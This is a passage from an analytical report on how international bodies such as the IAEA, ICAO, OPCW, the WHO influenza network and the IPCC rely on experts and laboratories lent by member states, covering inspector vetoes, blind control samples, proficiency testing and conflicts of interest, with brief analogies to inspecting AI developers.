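The IAEA kept some of the skill it had borrowed. When Libya gave up its secret programme in late 2003, the agency could send its own centrifuge experts because of what it had learned in Iraq. But it still had few people who understood weapons, and Libya turned out to have drawings and instructions for building a nuclear explosive. Member states agreed that only two inspectors, from different weapon states and with security clearances, would handle this part. The inspectors studied the documents and used them to look for the means to build the device.

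This arrangement limited the spread of the design, but it also meant that the rest of the agency could not check the two inspectors' conclusions about it. Only another person with a clearance could repeat their work, whereas a second laboratory can repeat the analysis of a dust sample. Choosing inspectors from two countries gave some protection, because each could contradict the other. Kelley still lists better security among the main lessons of the three campaigns, and wants it to meet the standard of classified work. He also argues that credibility depends on the inspectors' integrity, which a contract cannot guarantee.

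### ICAO's safety audits

ICAO's audits involve fewer dangerous secrets, so it can borrow auditors more freely. The national authorities it audits also nominate candidates for its audit teams. ICAO's *Short-term Secondment of Experts to the USOAP CMA* (2024) requires at least five years' experience, in most fields as an inspector for a national or regional authority. According to ICAO, candidates are screened and interviewed, take an online course and a preparation course, and are then assessed during a real mission. ICAO can reject nominees. Those who succeed join a roster, and their home authority agrees to release them for at least two assignments a year. The authority keeps paying their salary, while ICAO covers the costs of taking part.

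The roster had 114 auditors in April 2025, a small number for an organization with 193 member states, according to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025). Experienced staff are retiring, and ICAO's budget is held to zero nominal growth, so it does not rise with prices as the IAEA's zero-real-growth budget does. ICAO therefore cannot run the programme without auditors on loan.

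An audit produces findings in a fixed sequence, which ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) sets out:

1. An auditor works through a standard list of "protocol questions" and marks each one satisfactory or not. Missing evidence normally counts against the state.
2. The auditor groups related failures into a draft finding, which the whole team reviews. The state receives the drafts at a closing meeting.
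3. Headquarters reviews the findings and sends the state a draft report within 90 days. The state has 45 days to comment, and it must also propose a plan to correct the problems.
4. ICAO makes the final report available to all member states and publishes a standardized report of the state's results on its public website.

ICAO issued a new edition of the manual in 2023, but its 2025 paper describes the same basic process. The lent auditor gathers the evidence and proposes the finding, while ICAO's own staff decide whether to issue it. A committee at headquarters must also confirm any "significant safety concern", a failure that poses an immediate risk to international flights. If the state does not act on the concern by a deadline, ICAO notifies every other member.

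This seems a good way to use people who remain on a government's payroll, because the standard questions and the review make it hard for an auditor to invent a fault. These checks are probably less effective against leniency, since an auditor who wrongly marks an answer satisfactory leaves no finding for headquarters to examine. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because they know their own authority will face an audit one day, perhaps by a colleague from the state they are visiting.

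Auditors on loan to ICAO have the same duty of confidentiality as its staff, and the duty continues after their service ends. They may not make personal copies of a state's documents. At the end of a mission, they hand over their notes and must delete all electronic files from their computers before they leave. The audit's results become public, but the evidence stays confidential. Teams may visit airlines and other companies only with the state's officials, and any resulting finding is against the state, not the company.

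### Safety reviews of nuclear power plants

The IAEA also sends Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs) to judge how safely a nuclear power plant operates. OSART missions are peer reviews, in which practitioners from other countries compare the plant with the agency's safety standards. The IAEA's guide to the missions (2023) describes them as "neither a regulatory inspection nor audit".

The host has to request the mission and can tailor what it covers. The leader and deputy, both IAEA staff, visit the plant 12 to 18 months in advance to agree the scope, then recruit up to 16 outside experts. Each expert needs at least ten years in the nuclear field and five in a supervisory position, and nobody on the team may be a national of the host country.

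The reviewers read documents, interview staff, watch people at work and compare notes every evening. They must tie each recommendation to a particular IAEA safety standard. The plant's owner and the national regulator can comment on the report before the IAEA finalizes it. About four people from the original team return 12 to 18 months later and grade each issue as resolved, progressing satisfactorily or progressing insufficiently.

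A team like this can find things an outsider would miss. Someone who has supervised maintenance for years can tell whether a crew follows its written procedure or has only laid it out for the visitors. Plant staff may also speak more openly to a fellow operator who cannot fine them or shut them down. The lenders benefit too, since their experts see how another plant solves the same problems, a much less harmful benefit than the one intelligence services got from UNSCOM.

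The same features make these missions a poor way to catch plant managers who want to hide a problem. They have more than a year to prepare, and they help decide what the team will look at. If they ignore the advice, the plant may get a bad grade in the follow-up, but only the national regulator, not the IAEA, can order a repair. Reviewers may also hesitate to embarrass a plant whose managers could one day review theirs.

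It is hard to say how much safety the missions add, because the follow-up grades show whether a plant acted on the advice, not whether the team noticed the most important dangers. Member states seem to value the missions. The IAEA reports that they requested them more often after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, though the plants that most need a review may be the least likely to request one.

### The right to refuse an inspector

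States often have a say in who inspects them. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there. The state can object to an inspector at any time, even after accepting them, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's Board of Governors can take up the matter.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country, who had unique knowledge of enrichment. A state can use its veto to keep out an inspector it has good reason to distrust, but also to remove the people most likely to find something. The veto does most harm where the skill is rare, because the replacement will probably know less.

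Iraq had no such right in the 1990s. The Security Council had demanded immediate and unrestricted access, but in November 1997 Iraq expelled the American members of UNSCOM. UNMOVIC's wider recruitment made this tactic less useful, because Iraq could not as easily present one country as the real power behind the inspections.

ICAO lets states refuse its audit programme but not individual auditors. A state must sign an agreement before ICAO can audit it. It then learns the auditors' names at least 45 days before a visit, but the model agreement gives it no right to reject any of them. If a state refuses to sign, ICAO reports this to its governing council and informs all other members. This is probably the better rule where it is feasible, because refusing has public consequences and a state cannot quietly remove the most capable auditor. States may be less willing to accept it when inspectors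 will see military or commercial secrets.

Nationality rules also have to fit the available experts. A plant review can exclude the host country's nationals because many countries have people who know how to run a reactor. The agency could not have been as selective about who examined the weapon documents in Libya. Inspectors of AI developers might also have to come from very few countries.

An organization can also lose a right by not using it. The IAEA may in theory demand a "special inspection" when its ordinary rights of access are not enough. Kelley argues that it has in practice forfeited this power because it has tried to use it only twice, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The agency prefers "transparency visits", which both sides can call voluntary. These make a diplomatic crisis less likely, but a state that admits inspectors as a favour can refuse them the next time.

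## Laboratories run by member states

After bombing destroyed a nuclear facility in Iraq in the 1990s, IAEA inspectors could not take ordinary samples there, so they wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched, which revealed what the plant had been doing. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* describes this as the origin of a method its inspectors now use routinely.

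Dust samples, unlike the weapon documents in Libya, can safely go to several laboratories, because measuring a speck of uranium does not reveal how to build a bomb. But most of those laboratories belong to member states, and some also work on nuclear weapons.

### From the plant to the finding

Staff at the agency's own laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, pack the sampling kits in a clean room. Each kit holds two pairs of latex gloves, 6 to 10 cotton swipes and zip-lock bags. The inspector opens it only at the sampling site, wipes the surfaces several times, and seals the swipes in two layers of plastic. The instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, so a speck left over from an earlier inspection could look like evidence of secret enrichment.

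All the swipes go first to Seibersdorf, where staff screen them for radioactivity and for the main elements they contain, and give each one a code that hides the country and place it came from. The agency then orders two kinds of analysis, often at the same time in separate laboratories, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*. Bulk analysis is very sensitive, but it measures everything on a swipe together, so one highly enriched particle among thousands of ordinary ones would barely change the average. The agency therefore always orders particle analysis as well, which measures particles one by one.

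The European Commission's laboratory in Karlsruhe, Germany, uses a large mass spectrometer to analyse uranium in dust samples. The instrument first searches millions of particles for uranium and estimates its enrichment. It then precisely measures all the uranium isotopes in single particles. The two steps together take no more than 24 hours, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*, and the laboratory can handle about 100 samples a year.

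The laboratories send their results back to the IAEA, where staff compare and reconcile the measurements from different laboratories and techniques. According to an agency vacancy notice reposted by UNchannel, these staff also work out which nuclear activity could have produced the material and contribute to the agency's overall evaluation of the state. Only the agency therefore draws conclusions about a state, using measurements the laboratories make on samples from unnamed places.

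This division of labour limits what a biased laboratory can do, as long as it cannot guess where a sample came from. Although the samples are coded, a weapons laboratory that knows a good deal about another country's enrichment programme might recognize that programme's uranium.

### Too few laboratories

*The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reported that the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf could analyse no more than 20 percent of the environmental samples that inspectors collected. Over the previous decade, that collection had grown from about 300 to about 600 samples a year, which left at least 480 a year for other laboratories. The network had 25 qualified laboratories in twelve member states plus the European Commission. Processing a sample took a month longer on average than in 2019, mainly because these laboratories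 could not work any faster. A new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify.

All three authors work for the IAEA and were appealing for more laboratories, so they had some reason to stress the shortage. But it seems to have lasted, since in January 2026 the IAEA still listed more capacity for environmental samples among the 17 capabilities for which its safeguards department most needed outside help. The delay matters most when a first result looks suspicious, because inspectors may want to return before anyone cleans the site.

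The total of 25 also overstates how many laboratories can analyse swipes, because the agency qualifies members for five kinds of work, including the analysis of heavy water and of larger samples of nuclear material. The IAEA's larger ALMERA network had 201 laboratories in 90 countries in September 2025, according to the agency. ALMERA does not relieve the shortage in safeguards because it exists to measure radioactivity in the environment after an accident or a deliberate release.

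*Accomplishing the Mission*, an article on the modernization of Seibersdorf, reports that member states run and pay for the safeguards laboratories, and that the IAEA gets their services at nominal cost. This lets an agency with a flat budget use equipment it could never buy. However, a government can close a laboratory for reasons unrelated to safeguards, even if the agency needs it.

The United States has the largest share of the laboratories. *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, from the US government's Savannah River National Laboratory, counts 26 laboratories in 14 countries. Seven are American, six from the Department of Energy and one from the armed forces. According to *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples*, American results go to a body called the United States Network of Analytical Laboratories. If they still do, someone in the US system can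 see the work of several laboratories side by side, which makes those laboratories less independent of one another than their separate names suggest.

Britain contributes AWE Aldermaston, which makes the country's nuclear warheads. It can analyse evidence about other countries' nuclear ambitions because weapons establishments have long needed to measure tiny amounts of uranium and plutonium. Few other institutions have the instruments to do this. According to the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory, a network also lets laboratories routinely check each other's results. These checks are especially useful for detecting contamination, which can produce a false result even when a laboratory is honest.

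### Blind control samples

The IAEA also hides control samples among the real ones it sends to laboratories. The agency already knows what the controls contain, so a wrong result exposes carelessness or fraud.

Suppose that a share q of the samples a laboratory receives are controls, and that the laboratory falsifies k results at random. Each falsified result has a 1 − q chance of belonging to a real sample, in which case it goes undetected. The chance that all k go undetected is (1 − q)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With 10 percent controls and 20 falsified results, this is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

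| False results | 5% controls | 10% controls | 20% controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99% |

A laboratory that regularly makes up data to save work runs a high risk of being caught, as the bottom row shows. But a government that wants to protect an ally may need only one false result, and with 10 percent controls that result has a 90 percent chance of going undetected (top row).

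Even these odds depend on generous assumptions. The formula treats every false result as a separate draw, which makes little difference. With exactly 10 controls among 100 samples, the chance of catching a laboratory that falsifies 20 results rises slightly, to about 90 percent. The assumption that the laboratory cannot tell controls from real samples matters much more. If reference particles on fresh cotton lack the ordinary grime of a factory, an experienced analyst may spot them, and a laboratory that can spot every control runs no risk of being caught. A laboratory that cheats for political reasons also will not choose samples at random. If it recognizes the uranium it wants to hide, it can falsify only that result.

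The formula also assumes that the agency notices every false result on a control. This is reasonable when a laboratory invents a number, but not when it omits a finding. An analyst who searches millions of dust particles can leave out an awkward one and claim not to have found it, and honest analysts also miss particles. If the agency recognizes only half of the false results on controls, its chance of catching a laboratory that falsifies 20 results falls from 88 to 64 percent.

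More controls would help, but each one uses laboratory capacity that is already short. If 10 percent of samples were controls, they would use about 10 of the 100 analyses that a laboratory like the one in Karlsruhe does each year. Having a second laboratory analyse the same sample is a better defence against a single forged result, ideally a laboratory that answers to a rival government. The forged result would then disagree with the other laboratory's, even when the sample is real rather than a control, and the agency could ask a third laboratory to settle the disagreement.

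### Open examinations for chemical weapons laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, relies heavily on proficiency tests to decide which laboratories may work for it. Unlike with a blind control, the laboratory knows it is being tested. Such tests are common. The IAEA's *Laboratory proficiency testing* describes free ones that more than 500 environmental laboratories take each year, partly to find and correct their own mistakes.

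The designated laboratories of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) analyse samples from chemical plants, storage depots and investigations of alleged attacks. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state can seek designation. It must hold accreditation to an international quality standard and normally take at least one test every calendar year. Its three latest grades must be three As, or two As and a B. A laboratory that falls short receives no more real samples until it meets these requirements again, and the OPCW may withdraw its designation.

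In the test that ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean military research laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers. According to a presentation by Atas, participants in these tests receive two sets, each with a sample, a control and a "matrix blank", which is the same kind of material without the added chemicals. In the 2025–26 test, participants had to find seven chemicals. The OPCW (2026) reported that of the 25 regular participants, which included laboratories still hoping for designation, 12 received an A, 8 a B, 3 a C and 2 a D.

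The graders require evidence as well as the right answer. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but received a D because its data were not good enough to prove any of the identifications. Laboratories that make errors must explain in writing what caused them and what they have done about them before they can take the next test.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026, including four that were suspended. The published grades imply that the suspended laboratories are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories received only As. This is fairly good evidence that the OPCW grades laboratories on chemistry rather than politics, since the countries that provide most of its funding would hardly have chosen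 that result.

The OPCW also divides the work of running the tests among laboratories. For a 2026 test of biomedical samples, the OPCW (2025) chose a British defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results. Neither government could easily rig such a test to favour its friends. One weakness is that assisting laboratories receive a grade for their help. The South Korean and Spanish laboratories each got an A without having to identify any unknown chemicals in that round.

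Governments value designation, so the threat of losing it has some force. A British government release, reposted in Wired-GOV's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025), celebrated 25 unbroken years of designation and called it a "critical UK sovereign capability". Proficiency tests show that a state laboratory can analyse samples correctly, but it can still lie about a real sample because it always knows which samples are tests. To check whether the laboratory reports its findings honestly, an organization needs hidden controls and second opinions.

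### A control sample in the Salisbury case

In March 2018, a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW sent its own team to collect samples, and four designated laboratories analysed them and confirmed the identity of the nerve agent.

Then Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow had confidential information from one of the laboratories, in Spiez, Switzerland. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, he claimed that the samples contained a different chemical weapon, BZ, and its precursor, and that NATO countries had stocked BZ while Russia had never developed it. This implied that the poison could have come from the West.

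The OPCW's director-general replied that the precursor came from a control sample that the organization's own laboratory had prepared, and had nothing to do with Salisbury. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) records that two laboratories found and reported it. The control worked as intended, showing that the laboratories could find a chemical nobody had told them to expect.

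Confidentiality made the reply harder to verify. The OPCW does not tell states which laboratories analysed a sample, and it withholds the laboratories' full reports so that nobody can identify them. It had refused a Russian request for the names. The Spiez laboratory would neither confirm nor deny Lavrov's account because its contract barred it from doing so, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). Britain's ambassador to the OPCW called Lavrov's disclosure a breach of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

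This secrecy is useful because a government cannot pressure a laboratory if it does not know which one has the sample. But here the secret had apparently leaked to one government, and everyone else had to take the director-general's word about the control. If an organization left a sealed record of each control's contents with a neutral party before the analysis began, it could later prove what the control contained without naming any laboratory.

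### How the WHO's influenza network chooses a vaccine

The WHO's influenza network works in a more open and friendly setting, because it produces a forecast and nobody is accused of wrongdoing. Laboratories in more than 130 countries collect viruses from patients all year and send samples to seven larger laboratories called WHO collaborating centres. One of these belongs to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

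A collaborating centre is an existing institution, often a national public health laboratory, that the WHO designates for a renewable term, usually four years. The host institution normally pays for the work. The WHO pays to ship the samples, which costs far less than running the laboratories but gives it a role that no one else had to fill until recently.

Twice a year, experts from the collaborating centres and regulatory laboratories meet to recommend which strains the next vaccine should contain. About 50 of them spent a week in Istanbul in February 2026. They looked at how the virus was evolving worldwide, how well the last vaccine had worked, and which strains manufacturers could most easily mass-produce, according to Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). National regulators and drug companies then use the recommendation to license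 and make the vaccine, as ContagionLive's *WHO Releases 2025-2026 Influenza Vaccine Recommendations* explains.

This kind of judgement is checked against the next flu season. Nobody knows the right answer when the experts choose, so a blind control cannot test it. Manufacturers need at least six months, so the experts have to choose long before winter. In October 2025 researchers first reported a new variant, subclade K, after that season's shots had been made and distributed. The vaccine matched the circulating viruses poorly, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, but it is hard to blame the experts for missing a variant that spread after they had decided.

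Companies depend on the network to make their products, and since 2012 they have helped to pay for it. Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples a few years earlier, objecting that companies turned such viruses into vaccines that poor countries could not afford. The WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, makers of influenza vaccines, medicines and tests that use the network jointly pay the WHO a sum equal to half the network's running costs each year. The original estimate of those costs was $56.5 million, which made industry's share about $28 million. Manufacturers that receive viruses with pandemic potential must also promise something in return, such as a share of their pandemic vaccine.

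This money comes from companies with a direct interest in the network's work, but taking it under a fixed formula is relatively safe because a company cannot offer more for a convenient choice of strain or threaten to pay less after an inconvenient one. The network has faced greater danger from a government than from these companies.

### After the United States left the WHO

When the United States, then the WHO's biggest funder, stopped its funding in 2025, the WHO could pay for fewer shipments and the flow of virus samples slowed. That November, WHO officials declined to say how much it had slowed, according to Michigan Public (2025). Demetre Daskalakis, a former CDC official, worried that other countries might also become wary of sharing data with the CDC.

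By February 2026 the flow had recovered, and a WHO official reported that the laboratories had ended up sharing more viruses than before, despite the earlier drop in shipments. Many rich countries had started paying for their own shipments, which let the WHO spend its money on samples from poorer countries. Dan Jernigan, who led the CDC's centre for emerging infectious diseases until 2025, warned that the recovery "does not mean things are back to normal". His caution is reasonable because the new arrangement depends on voluntary payments that each country can stop.

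The United States gave up its vote in the WHO when its withdrawal took formal effect in January 2026, but the CDC's laboratory stayed in the network and continued much of the same work. CDC scientists joined the February meeting by video. The US health department said that they would only provide expertise, share surveillance data and contribute to the scientific discussion, and that the decision to leave the WHO stood. Michigan Public still counted the CDC among the seven collaborating centres at that time.

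The CDC may have lost influence. Jernigan argued that much of the persuading happens in person, and that other countries now had less reason to choose a virus that matched what was circulating in the United States. The vaccine recommended in February nevertheless includes subclade K, which had caused a surge in the United States, and a virus from Pennsylvania that the CDC had analysed. This is only weak evidence that the CDC kept its influence, because subclade K had spread around the world and the experts would surely have chosen it anyway.

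The CDC also benefits from staying, because it normally receives thousands of virus samples from other countries and about a dozen "candidate vaccine viruses", the raw material for mass-producing vaccines. A country that left completely would have to prepare for a pandemic with little more than its own samples.

### When several laboratories are better than one

A central laboratory is quicker to direct, keeps secrets among fewer people, and cannot be withdrawn by a government. The IAEA analyses nearly all of its samples of declared nuclear material at Seibersdorf, according to Balsley and colleagues, and sends mainly swipe samples to outside laboratories. But everyone in one building has the same managers, the same budget and possibly the same contamination, so outsiders have little way of knowing when the laboratory is wrong.

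Several laboratories are more trustworthy than one only if they answer the same question separately. Suppose two laboratories each give a particular wrong answer 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will give it in one case out of 400. If the errors have a common cause, both could give it in as many as one case out of 20, and the second laboratory's agreement would then add no evidence. Two laboratories under one ministry may have a common cause of error, as may two AI safety institutes that tested a model through the same restricted access from its developer.

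Laboratories in the IAEA's network check their instruments with reference particles, which are specks of precisely known content. Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL) runs one of only three programmes that the agency has qualified to make them. A bad batch could lead laboratories in several countries to agree on the same wrong result.

It also matters whether the organization can do without any one laboratory. The OPCW could suspend four of its 29 and still have 25 to choose from. The influenza network got through a year without its largest funder because other countries were able and willing to pay. The IAEA's network spreads the work over a dozen countries, but it depends on some much more than others. The American laboratories would be much harder to replace, because a new laboratory takes two to five years to qualify and the existing members are already behind.

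The organization needs enough skill of its own to set the tests and judge disagreements. The OPCW could answer Lavrov because its own laboratory had made the control sample. The IAEA has a similar ability through its laboratories at Seibersdorf, but that ability may not be secure. The safeguards department's priorities for outside help in 2026 include quality control of the laboratory network, so the agency is asking member states to support the checks on their own laboratories.

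## Unpaid scientists as authors: the climate panel

Unlike the uranium on a swipe, the damage a warmer climate will do to West African harvests cannot be measured in a laboratory. The evidence on such questions is spread across thousands of papers, often with conflicting findings. Governments gave the IPCC, the climate panel, the task of reading these papers and judging what they show as a whole. The panel relies on scientists it does not pay.

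### From the outline to the approved summary

Governments control the beginning and the end of an IPCC report, and scientists do most of the work in between. The 195 member governments elect a bureau of 34 people, mostly scientists, including the panel's chair and two co-chairs for each of its three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and ways to adapt, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. Each group produces a volume, and a shorter synthesis report follows.

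Under the IPCC's formal procedures (IPCC, 2013), invited experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its outline, schedule and budget. According to *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" to divert attention from the main causes of climate change. The outline still leaves authors much freedom in how they treat each topic, so a government can make a subject less prominent but cannot dictate the findings.

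Next, governments and observer organizations, which include universities and environmental groups, nominate authors. Eco-Business' *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* explains that a scientist normally applies to a national "focal point", often the environment ministry or the weather service, which forwards only some of the names. *Order of scientific assessment*, another scholarly account, reports that some qualified people never hear of the call or live in countries that nominate nobody. The bureau members of each working group then choose the authors, aiming for a range of views, countries and experience. They may also pick people whom nobody nominated but whose publications they know, so a government that declines to nominate a critic cannot be sure of keeping that critic out.

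Competition for places has grown. The table combines figures from an IPCC factsheet (2021) and the IPCC's author announcements for the sixth and seventh reports (2018, 2025).

| Report | Nominations | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 3,598 | 831 | 23% |
| Sixth | 2,858 | 721 | 25% |
| Seventh | 3,771 | 664 | 18% |

The count for the fifth report includes some people twice because more than one working group considered them. The factsheet also gives 743 authors for the sixth report, perhaps because some joined late. Scientists from developing countries and economies in transition made up 44 percent of the sixth report's authors and 51 percent of those chosen for the seventh.

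The authors assess published research, mainly from peer-reviewed journals, and must point out competing views that have significant scientific support. Other experts then review the first draft, and anyone with relevant expertise can register to do so, including scientists who work for companies. Both governments and experts review the second draft. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors properly consider every substantive comment. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see who asked for a change and, if the authors refused it, why.

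At the end, governments "accept" the long chapters without negotiating their wording. They "approve" the summary for policymakers (some 30 to 50 pages) line by line and by consensus. Lead authors are present and can object to any sentence that the chapters do not support.

### Who pays for the work

The IPCC's secretariat in Geneva has only about 15 people, who organize meetings and handle money and publicity but do not write the reports. Technical support units, one for each working group, do much of the daily work. Their staff run author meetings, sort tens of thousands of review comments, edit drafts and check figures. Each working group has two co-chairs, and the government of one co-chair's country, usually the richer, normally pays for the unit. That government in effect lends the IPCC a whole office, much as governments lend the IAEA individual cost-free experts.

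The authors are volunteers. Richard Alley, an ice researcher who has worked on past reports, told Inside Climate News that scientists can spend hundreds of hours on IPCC work (*Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*). If each of the 664 selected experts gave 500 hours, the total would be about 190 years of full-time work. The IPCC could hardly pay for this on its 2027 budget of $11.7 million (La Nación, *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*).

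Universities and public institutes bear much of the cost because they keep paying the authors' salaries. This gives the authors some independence from the IPCC, which cannot cut their pay. Scientists at government agencies have less protection, because their employer can order them to stop the work.

### Turning scattered judgements into usable wording

A finance ministry can make little use of thousands of studies until someone summarizes them, and a summary can easily make the findings sound more certain than they are. The IPCC therefore asks its authors to use "calibrated" language, meaning words with fixed definitions.

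The authors of a chapter first judge how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how well the studies agree (low, medium or high). They combine the two judgements into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where the evidence allows them to estimate a probability, they express it on a second scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
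| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is an example. Researchers estimate it from temperature records, ancient climates and the physics of clouds, which give somewhat different answers. The sixth report combined these results and gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. A government can infer that the authors see up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside that range. If that chance were split evenly between the two sides, the risk of more than 4°C could be one in six, which is enough to affect how high to build a sea wall.

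The scale makes judgements comparable across chapters and harder for a politician to exaggerate in either direction, but it does not make them correct. The IPCC's probabilities are the considered opinion of people who have read the same papers and talked to one another, and nobody will be able to check most of them for decades. The flu experts, by contrast, find out within a year whether they chose well.

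### The glacier error and the review of 2010

In 2007 the Working Group II volume of the fourth report claimed a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The claim came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine interview with a glaciologist. Glaciers of that size could not have melted so quickly. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors left the date in. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

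The error was in a long regional chapter and never reached the summary for policymakers, so governments had accepted the chapter without discussing it line by line. Reviewers noticed the problem, but the procedure failed because nobody made the authors deal with the objection.

After criticism of its fourth report, the IPCC invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of leading national science academies, to examine its procedures. In its review, published on 31 August 2010, the council judged the assessments successful overall but wanted review editors to make sure that authors answered important comments. It also criticized authors for expressing high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them. The IPCC made a number of improvements as a result, according to Hicks and Ward. In Kampala in November 2011, it made decisions on matters including the review of drafts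 and approval sessions (IPCC 2011). Its procedures now also include a protocol for dealing with suspected errors.

The council also found that the IPCC, 22 years after its foundation, had no conflict-of-interest policy. The IPCC adopted one in 2011. It covers authors, review editors, bureau members and the staff of the support units, who must declare professional and financial interests that could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. The policy treats strong opinions as a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and the IPCC tries to balance them by including authors with other views. For example, a scientist who has long argued for nuclear power has a bias, but one who owns shares in a reactor company may have a conflict. The declarations are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how strictly the IPCC applies the policy.

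### Authors from oil companies

Employees of fossil fuel companies have served as IPCC authors, and the 2011 policy does not exclude them. Scientists from ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco were among the 91 authors and review editors of the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. According to an analysis by the climate news site Carbon Brief, republished by Eco-Business, the authors chosen for the seventh report include one Saudi Aramco employee and five people who work at the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center, a Saudi think tank. Carbon Brief counted institutions and did not search for industry ties, so it would have missed an academic who consults for an oil company.

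Defenders of industry authors point out that oil companies employ some of the people who know most about storing carbon dioxide underground, and that a single author cannot control a chapter that has a dozen other authors and receives public review comments. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on private-sector insights, provided they avoid conflicts of interest. Critics reply that an oil company's employee has such a conflict by definition, since the employer loses money if governments act on the report. They would let company scientists submit evidence and review drafts but not write the text.

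The critics seem to have the better argument about principle, because a reviewer can contribute the same technical knowledge in public. But there are few company authors, and no clear case has emerged of one distorting a finding. The fossil fuel industry probably has more influence through governments. Saudi Arabia, which owns nearly all of Saudi Aramco, sends delegates who help to agree the outline, comment on the drafts and approve the summary.

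### What line-by-line approval changes

The summary is the part that ministers quote and journalists read. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the approval sessions, says this is why political struggle over the IPCC is most visible there. Sometimes the struggle is over a single word. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to a draft describing an "appreciable" human influence on the climate, and the wording became "discernible".

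The effect was much larger in Berlin in 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had removed almost 75 percent of the text on that subject from the Working Group III summary. They cut anything that made even one of them uncomfortable. The underlying chapter was not changed, and Stavins advised people to read that instead.

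Berlin was an exception. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared successive drafts and found that summaries generally grew by 17 to 53 percent during government review and approval. They shrank where governments could not agree on highly sensitive political issues. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, the authors made most of the changes before the session opened, in response to written comments, and these changes mainly improved clarity and rigour. Three of the four researchers had helped run an IPCC working group, so they had some stake in the result. It is also impossible to tell from a word count whether an added example replaced a blunt statement with a milder one. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that governments routinely strip out the science. They seem to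 do so mainly in sentences that affect what they might have to pay or promise, which may be the sentences that matter most.

The usual defence of line-by-line approval, that it commits governments to the result, is only partly right. Velasco and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that approval ensures political buy-in from all 195 governments, though they also warn that it is slow and may soften what a summary emphasizes. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, two months after governments had approved its summary by consensus. Still, a delegate who has agreed to every sentence cannot easily claim in later negotiations that the science is wrong, and these four governments objected to the verb without reopening the findings.

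### The United States withdraws

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the United States from the IPCC, but in practice the country had stopped taking part a year earlier. From February 2025 the State Department nominated no experts and paid for no travel, and the government missed both of that year's plenary sessions, its first absences since 1988, according to the American Geophysical Union's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*.

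NASA blocked one participant from a plenary session in China and ended its funding for a technical support unit, as Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported. The unit served Working Group III, whose co-chair, Katherine Calvin, was NASA's chief scientist. The administration later dismissed Calvin from NASA, but she remained co-chair because IPCC members had elected her and her employer could not remove her. The unit lacked this protection because a single government funded it.

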